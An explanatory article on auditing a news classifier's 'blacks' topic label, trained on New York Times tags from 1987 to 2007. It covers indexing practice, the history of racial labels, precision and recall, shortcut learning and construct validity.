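# Auditing a news classifier's label for a racial group: does it track the group or the stereotypes around it?

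## How a news article gets its topic labels

A topic label, or tag, is a short phrase that describes what a news article is about, such as "elections" or "education and schools". One article can have several. Newspapers have labelled their stories this way for more than a century, and researchers who study the press use the labels to measure how much attention a subject gets. There are far more articles than anyone could read, so software now does much of the labelling. This software is usually a classifier, a program that learns from articles people have already labelled and then assigns the same labels to new ones.

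When a classifier gives an article a tag that names a racial group, it may be responding to the group itself, or only to the group's name, to talk of racism, or to the crime, court and poverty stories in which newspapers have often covered the group. The tag alone doesn't show which. Finding out requires an audit, a set of tests on the finished program. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of one such label, "blacks". The classifier had learned from New York Times articles published from 1987 to 2007 and the tags that people at the Times had chosen for them.

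### Choosing tags at the Times

The indexers who tagged the articles had to choose tags from a fixed list, called a controlled vocabulary. Without one, some indexers would write "films" and others "movies", and a search for either word would miss part of the coverage. The Times list uses "motion pictures" for all stories about films, whatever word the reporter used.

A list of labels that grows over decades accumulates inconsistencies. Jodi Schneider, who explored the Times vocabulary when the paper opened it to outside programmers, found the broker E*Trade under two spellings, each with some data that the other lacked. Dogs came under science, but fossils did not. Schneider commented that classification systems tend to give insight into the worldview of the people who build and apply them. That worldview matters more when a label names a group of people than when it names dogs or fossils.

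Jennifer Parrucci is a senior taxonomist at the Times, one of the people who maintain its vocabulary of tags, and she has described how the newspaper tags articles. When a journalist creates an article in the publishing system, software checks the text against rules written by the taxonomists. A rule may depend on how often a phrase occurs, whether it appears in the headline or first paragraph, or which words share a sentence with it. The rule for obituaries, for instance, uses the newspaper's habit of opening with a sentence that says someone has died, followed by a short one giving the person's age. The software then suggests tags, with a relevancy score for each subject. An editor picks from these or searches the vocabulary for tags the software missed, and only tags that a person has selected are added to the article. Afterwards, the taxonomists read a selection of the day's articles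 to find missing or excessive tags, and they correct the rules that caused the errors.

The general rule is to "tag the focus of the article and not everything ...". Indexers call this aboutness. Under this rule, a report on turnout among Black voters gets a tag for Black people, but a report on a city budget that quotes a Black council member does not. Many articles fall between these two cases, and their tags depend on what an editor thought the story was about. An article without the tag may therefore still mention the group.

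Parrucci describes a later routine than the one that produced the tags of 1987 to 2007. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times built a robot to help make article tagging* (July 2015) described the process as "entirely manual" and reported that the Times's research lab was trying out a neural network that suggested tags as a journalist typed. That description must be incomplete, since Times staff were already checking machine-made tags by 2007. It is also uncertain whether the earlier indexers followed the same rule of aboutness. Some indexing services also tag every subject that an article treats at length, and under that looser rule a label for a racial group would apply to many more stories.

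### The Times corpus

The tags from those two decades became available to researchers in October 2008, when the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, released Sandhaus (2008), *The New York Times Annotated Corpus*. The Times corpus holds more than 1.8 million articles that the paper published between January 1, 1987 and June 19, 2007, excluding stories from wire services. Library scientists tagged over 1.5 million of them by hand. An algorithm tagged more than 275,000, and the website's production staff checked the results. Evan Sandhaus, a technologist at the Times, told linguists in a 2009 announcement that the New York Times Index did the hand-tagging, and that its indexers chose tags for people, places, topics and organisations from a controlled vocabulary.

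The Times corpus offered an unusually large supply of professionally tagged articles for teaching a computer to tag news, but the tagging was not uniform. Bhargava and colleagues cite work by Elena Mozzherina, who in 2013 documented inconsistencies in the tags over time and reassigned labels by grouping similar articles. A classifier trained on the whole corpus at once treats a tag from 1988 and a tag from 2006 as the same, even where the indexers' habits had changed in between. Such inconsistencies are also harder to check now, because the corpus's provider had withdrawn it from the consortium's catalogue by February 2024.

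### From tags to scores

The audited classifier learns from the articles in the corpus and the tags indexers gave them. It is multi-label, meaning it can give an article any number of tags, but it covers only the 600 most frequent. For each article, the correct answer is a row of 600 ones and zeros, with a one for each tag the article carries. The 600-tag limit excludes rarer tags, including the Asian-related labels in the corpus.

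A neural network works on numbers, so the words have to become numbers first. The classifier's builders used word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It gives every word a vector, which is a list of numbers (300 in the version used here). To set the numbers, a program goes through a huge body of text, predicts which words will occur near which, and adjusts the vectors slightly after each wrong prediction. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The vector for "judge" is close to the vector for "court", and the vector for a word that names a group of people is close to the vectors for whatever the press tended to mention alongside that group.

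The classifier's word vectors were pretrained on Google News text, so it reflects two bodies of journalism. The articles and tags came from the Times, while the associations between words came from a wider range of news outlets.

Next, the network combines the vectors of an article's words and computes one number, z, for each label. Bhargava and colleagues do not describe its layers, but in the standard design a last step squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

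score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Practitioners read each score as the probability that the label belongs on the article. The network computes each label's score separately, so the 600 scores need not add up to 1, and "blacks", "discrimination" and "elections" can all have high scores for the same article.

At the start of training, the scores are close to random. The training program compares them with the indexers' ones and zeros and computes a penalty for each error. If the article has the tag, the usual penalty is −ln(score), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. If the article lacks the tag, the penalty is −ln(1 − score). The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole corpus many times.

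The training procedure doesn't take into account why an indexer chose a tag. Suppose articles with the "blacks" label contained the word "police" more often than other articles did. Training would then adjust the weights to raise the label's score whenever "police" appears, because doing so lowers the total penalty, even though no indexer meant the tag to stand for police stories. A label can therefore come to track the circumstances in which a newspaper covered a group, even if nobody who built the classifier bore the group any ill will.

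### Thresholds and errors

People who use a tagging tool usually want a short list of tags rather than 600 decimal scores, so someone has to set a threshold above which the tool shows a label. Bhargava and colleagues used 0.2, which had earlier proved useful for displaying labels in their research tool.

Any threshold leaves some false positives, which are labels an article has but shouldn't, and some false negatives, which are labels it should have but doesn't. Poynter (2013), the site of a journalism institute, gives an example from the Associated Press, whose software tagged a story about Dallas Seavey, a former Greco-Roman wrestling champion who in 2012 became the youngest winner of the Iditarod sled dog race. The software correctly applied the tags "sled dog racing" and "Greco-Roman wrestling". It also applied "dogs", a false positive because the agency keeps that tag for pets, and omitted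 "record-setting event", a false negative.

Each judgement depends on a rule that someone at the agency wrote. The story does feature many dogs, and an editor who tagged only the focus of a story might well have also removed the wrestling tag, which the Associated Press counted as correct.

Two ratios sum up the errors over many articles. Precision is the share of labelled articles that deserve the label:

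precision = correct labels / (correct labels + false positives)

Recall is the share of deserving articles that received it:

recall = correct labels / (correct labels + false negatives)

The figures below are invented. They describe a batch of 1,000 articles, 50 of them about Black Americans, and a label meant to find those 50.

| Threshold | Correct labels | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
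|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 83% | 50% |

The higher threshold makes the labels more trustworthy but misses half the relevant articles. A researcher counting coverage may prefer the lower threshold because it misses fewer articles, while an editor who publishes the labels may prefer the higher one because fewer of them are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not very useful for a label this uncommon, because a program that never applied the label would be right on 950 of the 1,000 articles.

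The Associated Press required at least 85 percent precision and 85 percent recall of every tag in use. Heather Edwards, who managed special projects there, told Poynter that recall is "really hard to calculate", since nobody knows how many relevant articles a collection contains until someone reads through it and decides. The Times corpus allows an easier test, which treats the indexers' tags as the truth and measures how well the classifier reproduces them. But a classifier that copied every habit of the indexers, good and bad, would score 100 percent on that test, so high precision and recall show that it agrees with the indexers, not what the label responds to.

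### The classifier behind the "blacks" label

Bhargava and colleagues, who work at Northeastern University, the University of Copenhagen and the Media Ecosystems Analysis Group, were using the classifier in their own research on news when they came across "blacks" among the themes it assigned. More than 22,000 articles in the training data carry that label.

The audited classifier is unnamed in the audit but appears to be the *NYT-Based News Tagger*, which Jasmin Rubinovitz trained at the MIT Media Lab as part of *SuperGlue*, a project that annotated live television news, web pages and tweets. The tagger takes the plain text of a story and returns descriptors from the New York Times vocabulary. Like the audited classifier, it combines the Times corpus with the Google News word2vec vectors. Its main known user is Media Cloud, a database of online news with tools for studying it.

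The people overlap as well. Rahul Bhargava, the audit's lead author, helped design the word2vec feature that Media Cloud introduced in *Word Spaces* (2018), and he and Rubinovitz co-wrote *Gobo* (2019) with six others, a paper on giving people control over social media algorithms. All this makes the match likely, but it is still an inference, and the tagger's published description doesn't give a number of labels to compare with the audit's 600. If the inference is right, the "blacks" label was widely used, because Media Cloud's developers wrote that they ran Rubinovitz's tagger on every news story they collected.

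Other groups trained models on the same tags. The Tegmark Group at MIT developed MIT News Classify, a free software package, in the summer of 2020 and used some of its models in the Improve The News project. One of the models uses GPT-2, an early large language model, to turn a whole article into 768 numbers, and a second network predicts the tags from those numbers.

The sample results in MIT News Classify's *GPT-2* documentation are poor. For a sentence about the Milwaukee Bucks boycotting a basketball game after police shot Jacob Blake, a Black man, the model returned "recordings (video)" and "hurricanes and tropical storms". For a long report on the protests that followed in August 2020, it returned "libraries and librarians", "serial murders" and "presidential election of 2004". A few samples can't establish an error rate, but they show that a classifier of this family can make errors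 that have no visible connection to any stereotype. An auditor who finds one odd label on one article has to rule out that kind of error before calling the label biased. The 2004 election label appeared on a 2020 story because the model's label vocabulary stopped growing when the corpus did.

Bhargava and colleagues wanted to know which concepts the classifier had learned to associate with the "blacks" label from its training articles, and how those concepts affected their own use of the classifier. They first counted how often the label and the word "blacks" appeared in the Times corpus over the years, and checked which other labels were applied to the same articles as the "blacks" label. Then they compared scores across four sets of articles. Two sets of 5,000 came from the training data, one with the label and one without. The other two were held-out articles (not used in training) from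 April 2023, with 437 from news outlets that serve Black communities in the United States and 8,163 from national outlets. From each set they took twenty articles that scored above 0.2 and estimated how much each word had raised or lowered the score. They also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in every set. Finally, they hand-picked eight articles to look for false positives and false negatives on newer subjects, including anti-Asian discrimination during the COVID-19 pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement.

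## The name of a group label and the rule for applying it

Every topic label has a name, which readers see, and a rule by which indexers decide which articles get it. Either can be wrong before any software learns from the tags. Indexers can apply a label to all the right articles or to a skewed selection of them, whether its name is offensive or respectful. Bhargava and colleagues became suspicious of the "blacks" label because of its name, which they call "antiquated and othering", though it was ordinary newspaper English in 1987, when the Times corpus begins.

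### From "colored" to "African American"

The standard name for Black Americans has changed three times since the nineteenth century. Tom W. Smith, in *Changing Racial Labels* (1992), traced the changes through public debate and survey questions. "Colored" was the dominant term in the mid- to late 1800s. Its supporters liked that it covered people of mixed ancestry, while critics thought it too broad because it could also include Asians. "Negro" gradually replaced it, with the backing of the influential Black leaders Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois. One argument for "Negro" was that it could be a noun or an adjective, and the noun didn't need "people" after it. Style guides now object to "blacks" for nearly the same reason, that it is used as a noun without "people."

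Supporters of "Negro" also campaigned for a capital N. The Times adopted it in 1930, calling the change "an act of recognition of racial self-respect" in an editorial. By the 1960s activists were attacking the word itself as a name that white people had imposed. Even so, when Gallup asked Black Americans in 1969 which name they liked most, 38 percent chose "Negroes" and 19 percent chose "Blacks", while 26 percent said they liked "Blacks" least. Opinion then changed quickly. By one of Smith's counts, the share of national survey questions that used "Black" rose from 2.6 percent in 1965–69 to 84.1 percent in 1970–74.

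In December 1988, near the end of the Times corpus's second year, Ramona Edelin of the National Urban Coalition proposed the name "African American" at a meeting of Black leaders in Chicago. The Reverend Jesse Jackson became the spokesman for the campaign to adopt it. Supporters wanted a name that referred to a culture and a homeland, as "Italian American" does, rather than to skin colour. Opponents said that Africa has many cultures, that Black Americans had almost no actual ties to them, and that the debate over the name drew attention away from poverty.

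Black Americans have not settled on either "Black" or "African American". In a 2021 Gallup poll of Black adults, 17 percent preferred "Black", 17 percent preferred "African American" and 58 percent said it did not matter. The answers depend on the options offered. In a 2011 poll for NBC News and the Wall Street Journal that did not include "does not matter", 42 percent of Black respondents chose "Black" and 35 percent chose "African American". Among American adults of all races, Ipsos (2021) found 81 percent favourable to "Black" and 72 percent to "African American".

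The linguist John McWhorter (2025), in *It's time to let go of "African American"*, argued that the term had always felt like a euphemism. He also thought that Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, had done nothing wrong by ticking "Black or African American" on a college application, because Mamdani, who is of South Asian descent, had lived in Uganda as a child. An indexer who took the label "African Americans" literally might apply it to a profile of Mamdani, though the label's usual meaning would exclude him.

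The Times changed its wording along with the rest of the country. *The New York Times' changing racial labels* (Sillesen, 2015) reports that Nicholas Subtirelu, then a doctoral student in linguistics, counted racial names in the paper from 1851 to 2014 and found two abrupt shifts, one around the Civil War and Reconstruction and the other during the civil rights movement. In the 1990s the paper began to use "African-Americans" but kept using "blacks" and "black people", so an indexer of those years who picked the tag "blacks" was using one of the paper's normal words.

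A second count of the group's names in the Times is harder to trust. According to the University of Arkansas' *Sociologists Study Evolution Of Name Identity Among Black Americans*, Anthony Woart and Magalene Harris Taylor found ten uses of "African American" and 1,149 of "black" in 1999. The Times published tens of thousands of articles that year, so their search probably missed most uses of both names.

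Opinion articles that use "Black" discuss bias and discrimination more than those that use "African American". In experiments with 1,204 white American adults, participants associated "Black" with bias and discrimination, and "African American" with civil rights and equality. A classifier that learns from words could learn the same difference, and might then score two articles about the same people differently because their writers used different names for the group.

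### The plural noun and the capital letter

Most present-day objections to "blacks" are to its use as a noun, which reduces people to their race, whereas "Black people" also refers to them as people. The Library of Congress, whose subject headings are used by libraries across the United States, accepted this argument and changed its heading "Blacks" to "Black people". State of Wyoming's *Black People*, an archive's copy of the new record, includes the sources the Library consulted in 2021. One is an essay that calls the noun "the grammatical equivalent of de-personization". Another is the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which treats the singular as offensive but notes that Black people still commonly use the plural, though more and more people find that offensive too.

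Journalists' organisations also differ over the plural noun "Blacks". The Associated Press's 2020 guidance, set out in Daniszewski's *AP Stylebook updates race-related terms*, is that reporters should never use the singular noun. The AP often prefers "Black people" for a group but generally accepts "Blacks" when space or sentence construction requires it. The National Association of Black Journalists (NABJ) rejects both the singular and the plural noun in its style guide, revised in February 2025. An earlier version allowed "Blacks" in headlines, according to the Diversity Style Guide's *African American, African-American, Black, black*. A topic label has about as little room as a headline, so an editor could defend "Blacks" as a tag under the AP guidance but not under NABJ's current rule.

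AP, NABJ and the Times all adopted the capital B in the summer of 2020, after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd. AP said the word conveys a shared history, identity and community. Marc Lacey, the Times's national editor, called the capital "the difference between a color and a culture" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *Conversations about the change*). AP left "white" in lower case, arguing that relatively few white people regard white as their ethnic identity. Some editors and readers objected, and the argument continues. In *Discrimination Against White?*, a commentary for the Black news site EURweb, Buford (2026) asked whether the unequal treatment reinforces the divisions it is meant to challenge.

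Capitalization may also affect how software processes the word. The Google News word vectors have separate entries for "Black" and "black". In the Times corpus, which ends in 2007, "Black" in mid-sentence was mostly part of a surname or a title such as "Black Panthers". In newer articles it usually refers to the group. The effect on the audited classifier depends on whether its builders converted all text to lower case first, which Bhargava and colleagues do not report.

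### Which articles the rule lets in

Librarians write their rules in scope notes, which are short instructions attached to a heading. Under the note for "Black people", which the State of Wyoming record reproduces, a work about a country where most people are Black gets the headings for that country. Cataloguers add "Black people" only if the work "discusses Black people apart from other groups in the country".

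Without the rule, nearly every book about Ghana's farms, schools or elections would carry the heading, and a search for it would return too much to be useful. But under the rule, a history of Black farmers in Brazil gets the heading and a history of farming in Ghana does not. The heading is therefore applied to Black people where they are one group among several rather than the population as a whole, and it marks a difference from whatever the cataloguer takes to be normal for the country.

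The Library of Congress has a similar note for "White people", a heading for sociological works about white residents of a country, "especially in countries where they are a minority". The two notes are nearly parallel, but they lead to different results in a country with a white majority, where a book about suburban families who all happen to be white would seldom get a racial heading.

Suppose a newspaper applied the same rule to two school board elections. In one town, a Black candidate is challenging a white incumbent, and the reporter writes about how the town's Black and white voters see the schools. In the other, both candidates and nearly all the voters are Black, and the reporter writes about bus routes. Only the first article would get the label. A classifier trained on many such decisions would learn to detect contrast between groups, and words about conflict or discrimination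 would raise the score because they often appear in articles that draw that contrast.

Suppose that of 50 articles about Black Americans, 35 discuss them apart from other groups and 15 include them without singling them out. Indexers who follow the rule label only the 35. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly has a recall of 100 percent against those labels, but 35 / 50 = 70 percent against all the articles about the group. The 15 it misses are likely to be the most ordinary ones, about bus routes or church suppers.

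There is no evidence that the Times used the Library's note, which librarians wrote for books, but the looser principle of aboutness could have a similar effect. An editor who asks whether race is the focus of a story will more readily say yes when the story sets one group against another. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) treats this kind of problem as a form of historical bias and describes how controlled vocabularies carry their designers' priorities into the classification of old photographs.

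### "Blacks" and "blacks (in US)"

The Times vocabulary also had a label called "blacks (in US)". Bhargava and colleagues describe it as closely related to "blacks" and list it first among the labels that appeared on the same articles as "blacks". They do not explain how the two labels differ.

The simplest guess is that "blacks" covered Black people anywhere, and "blacks (in US)" only those in the United States. Times tags often use brackets to narrow a subject. *Below the Fold*, Alcorn's dashboard built on Times articles since 2000, gives "Governors (US)" and "Basketball (College)" as examples. The counts are compatible with this guess, since "blacks" was so much more common that at least 13,000 articles must have had it without "blacks (in US)".

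However, library headings show why it is risky to infer a rule from a name. The Library of Congress uses "Black people--United States" for works on Black people who live in the country temporarily, such as foreign students. It puts works on Black citizens under "African Americans", so a reader who relied on the words alone would misjudge the first heading's scope.

The two Times labels could also have come from different taggers, one from the library scientists and the other from the algorithm. If the taggers used different names for the same subject, an article that went through both would have both labels. The name could also have changed at some point between 1987 and 2007, but that alone would not explain why the labels so often appear together.

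The answer matters most for South Africa. The corpus covers the last years of apartheid and Nelson Mandela's election as president in 1994, and reporters wrote about Black South Africans in stories about police, courts, segregation and voting. If those stories carried the "blacks" label, the classifier learned the label partly from coverage of another country's politics, and a high score for an article about Johannesburg would be correct; otherwise, it would be a false positive. Bhargava and colleagues treat the label as a name for Black Americans, but neither the audit nor the published descriptions of the Times vocabulary show whether it also covered Black South Africans.

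Anyone who still has a copy of the corpus could check, because the indexers tagged places as well as topics. The check needs only the articles that carry "blacks" but not "blacks (in US)":

South African share = articles in this set with a South Africa tag / all articles in this set

A large share would show that indexers also applied the label to people outside the United States. A share near zero in years when the Times covered South Africa heavily would suggest that they reserved the label for Americans or used another tag for South Africans.

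### Renaming the label

The easiest way to fix an outdated label is to rename it. In 2000 the Library of Congress replaced "Afro-Americans" with "African Americans", which affected over 600 headings, according to Tignor (2017) in *Critical Cataloging*. When it later replaced "Blacks" with "Black people", it kept "Blacks" and "Negroes" in the record as former headings, so that people who search for the old words can still find the new heading.

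The rule stayed the same when the name changed. Tignor quotes the earlier scope note, under "Blacks", and its instruction about mostly Black countries is the same as in the current note. The renaming was also incomplete. The Library's list of changes abolishes the heading "Blacks--United States", but the revised note under "African Americans" in the same list still gives it as the heading for temporary residents.

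Some organisations deliberately separate a topic's name from its meaning. IPTC, which maintains a shared list of topics for news agencies, gives each topic a permanent code. It said in early 2021 that it changes labels only to make them clearer and that "we never change the meaning of a term". For instance, it changed "synchronised swimming" to "artistic swimming", and articles tagged under the old name needed no correction.

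That policy is harder to keep when editors choose tags by their names. In the same release, IPTC changed "traffic crime" to "reckless driving". Driving without a licence is a traffic crime but isn't necessarily reckless, so an editor might have used the tag for it before the change but not afterwards. The same code would then cover different kinds of articles in different years. Renaming "blacks" as "African Americans" would carry a similar risk. Not all Black people are African American, as NABJ points out, so editors might stop using the tag for articles about Jamaican immigrants or Black South Africans.

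A new name has no such effect on a classifier that is already trained, like the audited one. The classifier computes its 600 scores in a fixed order, and a separate list gives the name for each position. If "blacks" is at position k, the network computes score k from the words of the article, and if that score is above the threshold, the software looks up name k and displays it. Changing name k to "Black people" changes only the name displayed. The weights that determine the score stay the same, so an article that scored 0.31 before still scores 0.31, and every false positive and false negative remains. The new name may even make the errors harder to find. Bhargava and colleagues could at least tell from the old name that the label came from another period, while "Black people" would look current on a screen in 2026 even though the label's training articles stop in 2007.

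Renaming a label can change a tagger's results if the tagger takes label names as input. For example, if an editor gives a large language model an article and a list of tags to choose from, the model may apply "blacks" and "Black people" to different articles. To change the audited classifier's behaviour, people would have to write a rule, label enough articles by it, and train the network again.

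Archives that can't redo their old labels sometimes explain them instead. DE-BIAS (2024), a European project on harmful language in cultural collections, published a vocabulary of nearly 250 English terms with notes on their history and, where appropriate, alternatives. Its developers hold that replacing offensive language is "not always feasible or advisable". They also built a tool that finds the terms in catalogue descriptions, but left some terms out because the descriptions often had too little context to show which sense was meant, which led to too many false positives. A similar note on the "blacks" label could give the dates of its training articles and warn users that its scope outside the United States is unknown.

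## What it means for a label to track a group

Nobody wrote a rule for the audited classifier. To find out what rule its weights implement, an auditor has to propose several, work out how each would score particular articles, and look for articles that the rules would score differently.

### Six explanations for a high score

The simplest explanation, the name hypothesis, is that words such as "blacks" or "African-American" raise the label's score whatever the article is about. Under the members hypothesis, the score rises for any story with Black people in it. Under the narrower group hypothesis, it rises only for stories about Black people as a group, such as a report on how they vote or how a housing law would affect them.

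News often features members of a group without discussing the group. Pew Research Center's *Media, Race and Obama's First Year* (2010) found that mainstream coverage of African Americans during Obama's first year as president focused more on specific episodes than on how broader issues affected Black people generally. The biggest story was a white police officer's arrest of a Black Harvard professor.

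Under the racism hypothesis, the label responds to stories about racism against anyone. Bhargava and colleagues suspected this early on. In their abstract, they call the label partially a general "racism detector", but after examining two articles on anti-Asian hate they concluded that it was not an effective proxy for stories about racism across groups. In *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a summary for Media Cloud, Savage (2025) wrote that articles with words like "racial" or "minorities" were "automatically flagged". The audit found only that such words tended to raise the score, not that every article containing them crossed the threshold.

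The settings hypothesis is that police, courts and poverty raise a story's score even when no Black person appears in it. Finally, the habits hypothesis is that the classifier applies the label wherever the Times indexers of 1987 to 2007 would have, inconsistencies included. This hypothesis makes no claim about subject matter, so its predictions can only be found by looking up how the indexers tagged similar stories.

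Several of these can be true at once, because every word in an article can affect the score. An audit might find that the name accounts for most of a typical high score and that police settings add a little.

### Six hard cases

Most articles don't help us choose between the six hypotheses. For example, a report on police discrimination against Black drivers should score high under all of them. The table gives predictions for six invented articles that are more informative, with "yes" meaning a high score. Of these articles, only the crime report mentions police, courts or poverty.

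| Article | Name | Members | Group | Racism | Settings | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of a Black astronomer that never mentions race | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Black newspaper's story on a local bakery, which it once calls "Black-owned" | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Report on anti-Asian hate that mentions no Black people | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Report on a Black Lives Matter protest that writes only "BLM" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
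| Crime report that names a mostly Black district but nobody's race | No | Probably | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Chess report that mentions "black" | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The chess report isolates the name hypothesis, and the anti-Asian hate report isolates the racism hypothesis. The crime report is less decisive because a high score could come from the police setting, the people in the story, or the district's name, if the press often mentioned that district together with Black residents. The astronomer's profile helps here because it features a member of the group and none of the settings. No case in the table clearly separates the group hypothesis from the habits hypothesis, so comparing those two requires the indexers' own tags.

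A low score is sometimes hard to interpret because the classifier reads only text. It can't see the astronomer's photograph, so a low score may mean only that the article offered no clue. A high score would be more informative. Classifiers can pick up indirect clues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a hiring tool at Amazon that inferred applicants' gender from the names of women's colleges. A degree from Howard University, which is historically Black, could be a similar clue in the astronomer's profile. A low score for the protest story might mean that the label depends on the group's name, or only that the classifier's training data never used "BLM" in this sense.

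The bakery story is more typical of the Black press than a story about racism is. According to CUNY's *Leading the Way & Providing Critical Coverage*, 23 percent of articles in Black media around the time of the George Floyd protests mentioned racism and related issues, compared with 8 percent in mainstream media. If the racism hypothesis is right, Black outlets would therefore get the label nearly three times as often as mainstream ones, but still on fewer than a quarter of their articles. Bhargava and colleagues started from what they call a naive expectation that the label would apply strongly to Black media, which fits the members hypothesis. Under the group hypothesis, most bakery stories should score low, and low scores for a Black newspaper would not be a fault.

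The chess case has happened with a different kind of classifier. In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within 24 hours. Radić guessed that talk of "black against white" had caused the ban, though YouTube gave no specific reason. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, then ran two hate-speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The classifiers flagged only 1.25 percent and 0.43 percent of the comments. The researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4 percent were harmless, with words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" as the likely triggers.

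Those classifiers date from 2020 or earlier and were built to detect hate speech, so the result doesn't directly apply to a news classifier. An auditor also has to test each form of the word separately. Chess reports contain "black" or "Black" but rarely "blacks", so a label that depended on the plural noun would pass the chess test even though it responded only to a name for the group.

### Shortcut learning

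A classifier can follow the wrong rule and still do well on the usual tests. Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such cases under the name shortcut learning. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

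At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three score well on any test that uses similar pictures. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. The intended rule also works on the data that differ.

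For the "blacks" label, data of the same kind would be Times articles from 1987 to 2007 that the builders held back from training. In those articles, the group's name, talk of discrimination and the indexers' tag tended to occur together, so a classifier could get good precision and recall with any of several rules. Testing it on articles that have only some of these features, like the six in the table, is the equivalent of moving the stars.

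Geirhos and colleagues also recommend testing a crude rule first. Here, that rule could be to apply the label whenever an article contains the word "blacks". If this rule matched the indexers' tags about as well as the classifier did, there would be little reason to think the classifier recognises anything more than a word. Bhargava and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The idea of a shortcut only partly fits the "blacks" label. In the star example, the training labels were correct, but the network relied on a misleading cue. The Times tags may themselves be skewed, and a classifier that learned the skew would be doing what its training rewarded. A true shortcut can be corrected by training on articles where the misleading cue appears without the tag or the tag appears without the cue, but skewed tags have to be replaced.

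### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to infer things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, from things they can observe. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea to the study of software. One of its examples is a set of health-care programs that used patients' expected costs to measure how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. In one such program, only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

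For the "blacks" label, the construct is how much an article is about Black people, and the measurement is the classifier's score. Reliability, which Jacobs and Wallach describe as similar inputs giving similar outputs, comes before validity. The classifier's weights are fixed, so it always gives the same text the same score. A harder test is whether it gives similar scores to two reports that describe the same event in different words.

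Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. Face validity is whether the results look plausible, which an auditor can judge by reading articles with high scores. It is a weak test, since a label that tracked police stories would also give high scores to many articles about Black people. Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. If the label misses ordinary stories about Black people, such as those about bus routes and church suppers, it lacks content validity even if every article it labels is labeled correctly. Content validity also requires researchers to say which meaning of a disputed construct they are using.

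Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Agreement with the classifiers in MIT News Classify would be weak evidence of it, because they were trained on the same Times tags and could share the same faults. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that several programs for estimating whether defendants will reoffend agree with one another partly because they all count arrests as crimes.

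Discriminant validity matters most for the hypotheses in the table. It requires that a measure correlate with other constructs only as much as they are related to the construct it is meant to measure. Articles about Black Americans discuss racism more often than other articles do, so the "blacks" score should correlate somewhat with talk of racism. A correlation stronger than the real overlap would be a fault, and to detect it an auditor needs people to read articles and measure that overlap.

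Predictive validity and hypothesis validity both concern how useful a measure is. The first requires it to predict related facts that nobody built into it, and the second requires it to support findings that researchers have good reason to believe. For example, a count of "blacks" labels in 2009 should jump in July, when the Harvard professor's arrest was in the news. But a label that responded to police stories or to talk of racism would jump too, so passing this test would not favour any of the three explanations. The last part, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measurements.

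Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. An auditor can show which uses of the label the evidence supports, but can't certify the label as valid. High overall agreement with human labels is not enough to show validity either. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that language models that scored above 0.95 on a hate-speech test missed more hateful statements when the target was women.

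### From the indexers' tags to the score

The case against the "blacks" label rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Indexers applied the label mostly to articles with certain contexts, such as discrimination, police and courts.
2. A classifier reproduces the regularities in its labels.
3. Therefore its score rises with those contexts, even where the group is absent.

The evidence does not support "mostly". Bhargava and colleagues report that "discrimination" accompanied "blacks" 17.34 percent of the time and "racial relations" 8.85 percent. If these are shares of the articles labelled "blacks", at most 26.19 percent of those articles had either label. The other three of the five most frequent companions were "politics and government", "education and schools" and "elections", so none of the five was a crime or police label. Bhargava and colleagues write that police and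 law enforcement labels were also frequent companions, but they give no figure. Labels can understate a context, because a story about a school may describe a lawsuit without getting a label for courts.

The argument can do without "mostly". A context is informative if it is merely more common in labelled articles than in others. The effect on a well-fitted score follows from Bayes' rule, where odds are the probability of the label divided by the probability of no label:

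odds given the context = overall odds × (share of labelled articles with the context / share of other articles with the context)

The "blacks" label is on 1.2 percent of the Times corpus, so the odds that an article has it are 0.012 / 0.988, or about 0.012. Suppose that 30 percent of labelled articles had a police setting, against 10 percent of the others (both figures are invented). A police setting would then triple the odds to 0.036, a probability of 3.5 percent, which is still far below the threshold of 0.2. Reaching the threshold would require multiplying the original odds by about 21. Three independent contexts that each tripled the odds would be enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, but police, courts and poverty often appear in the same stories, so they are not independent.

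A modest skew in the tags can raise thousands of scores slightly without putting a wrong label on any article. This may not matter to an editor who sees only the labels, but it would matter to a researcher who averages the scores or a newsroom that lowers the threshold.

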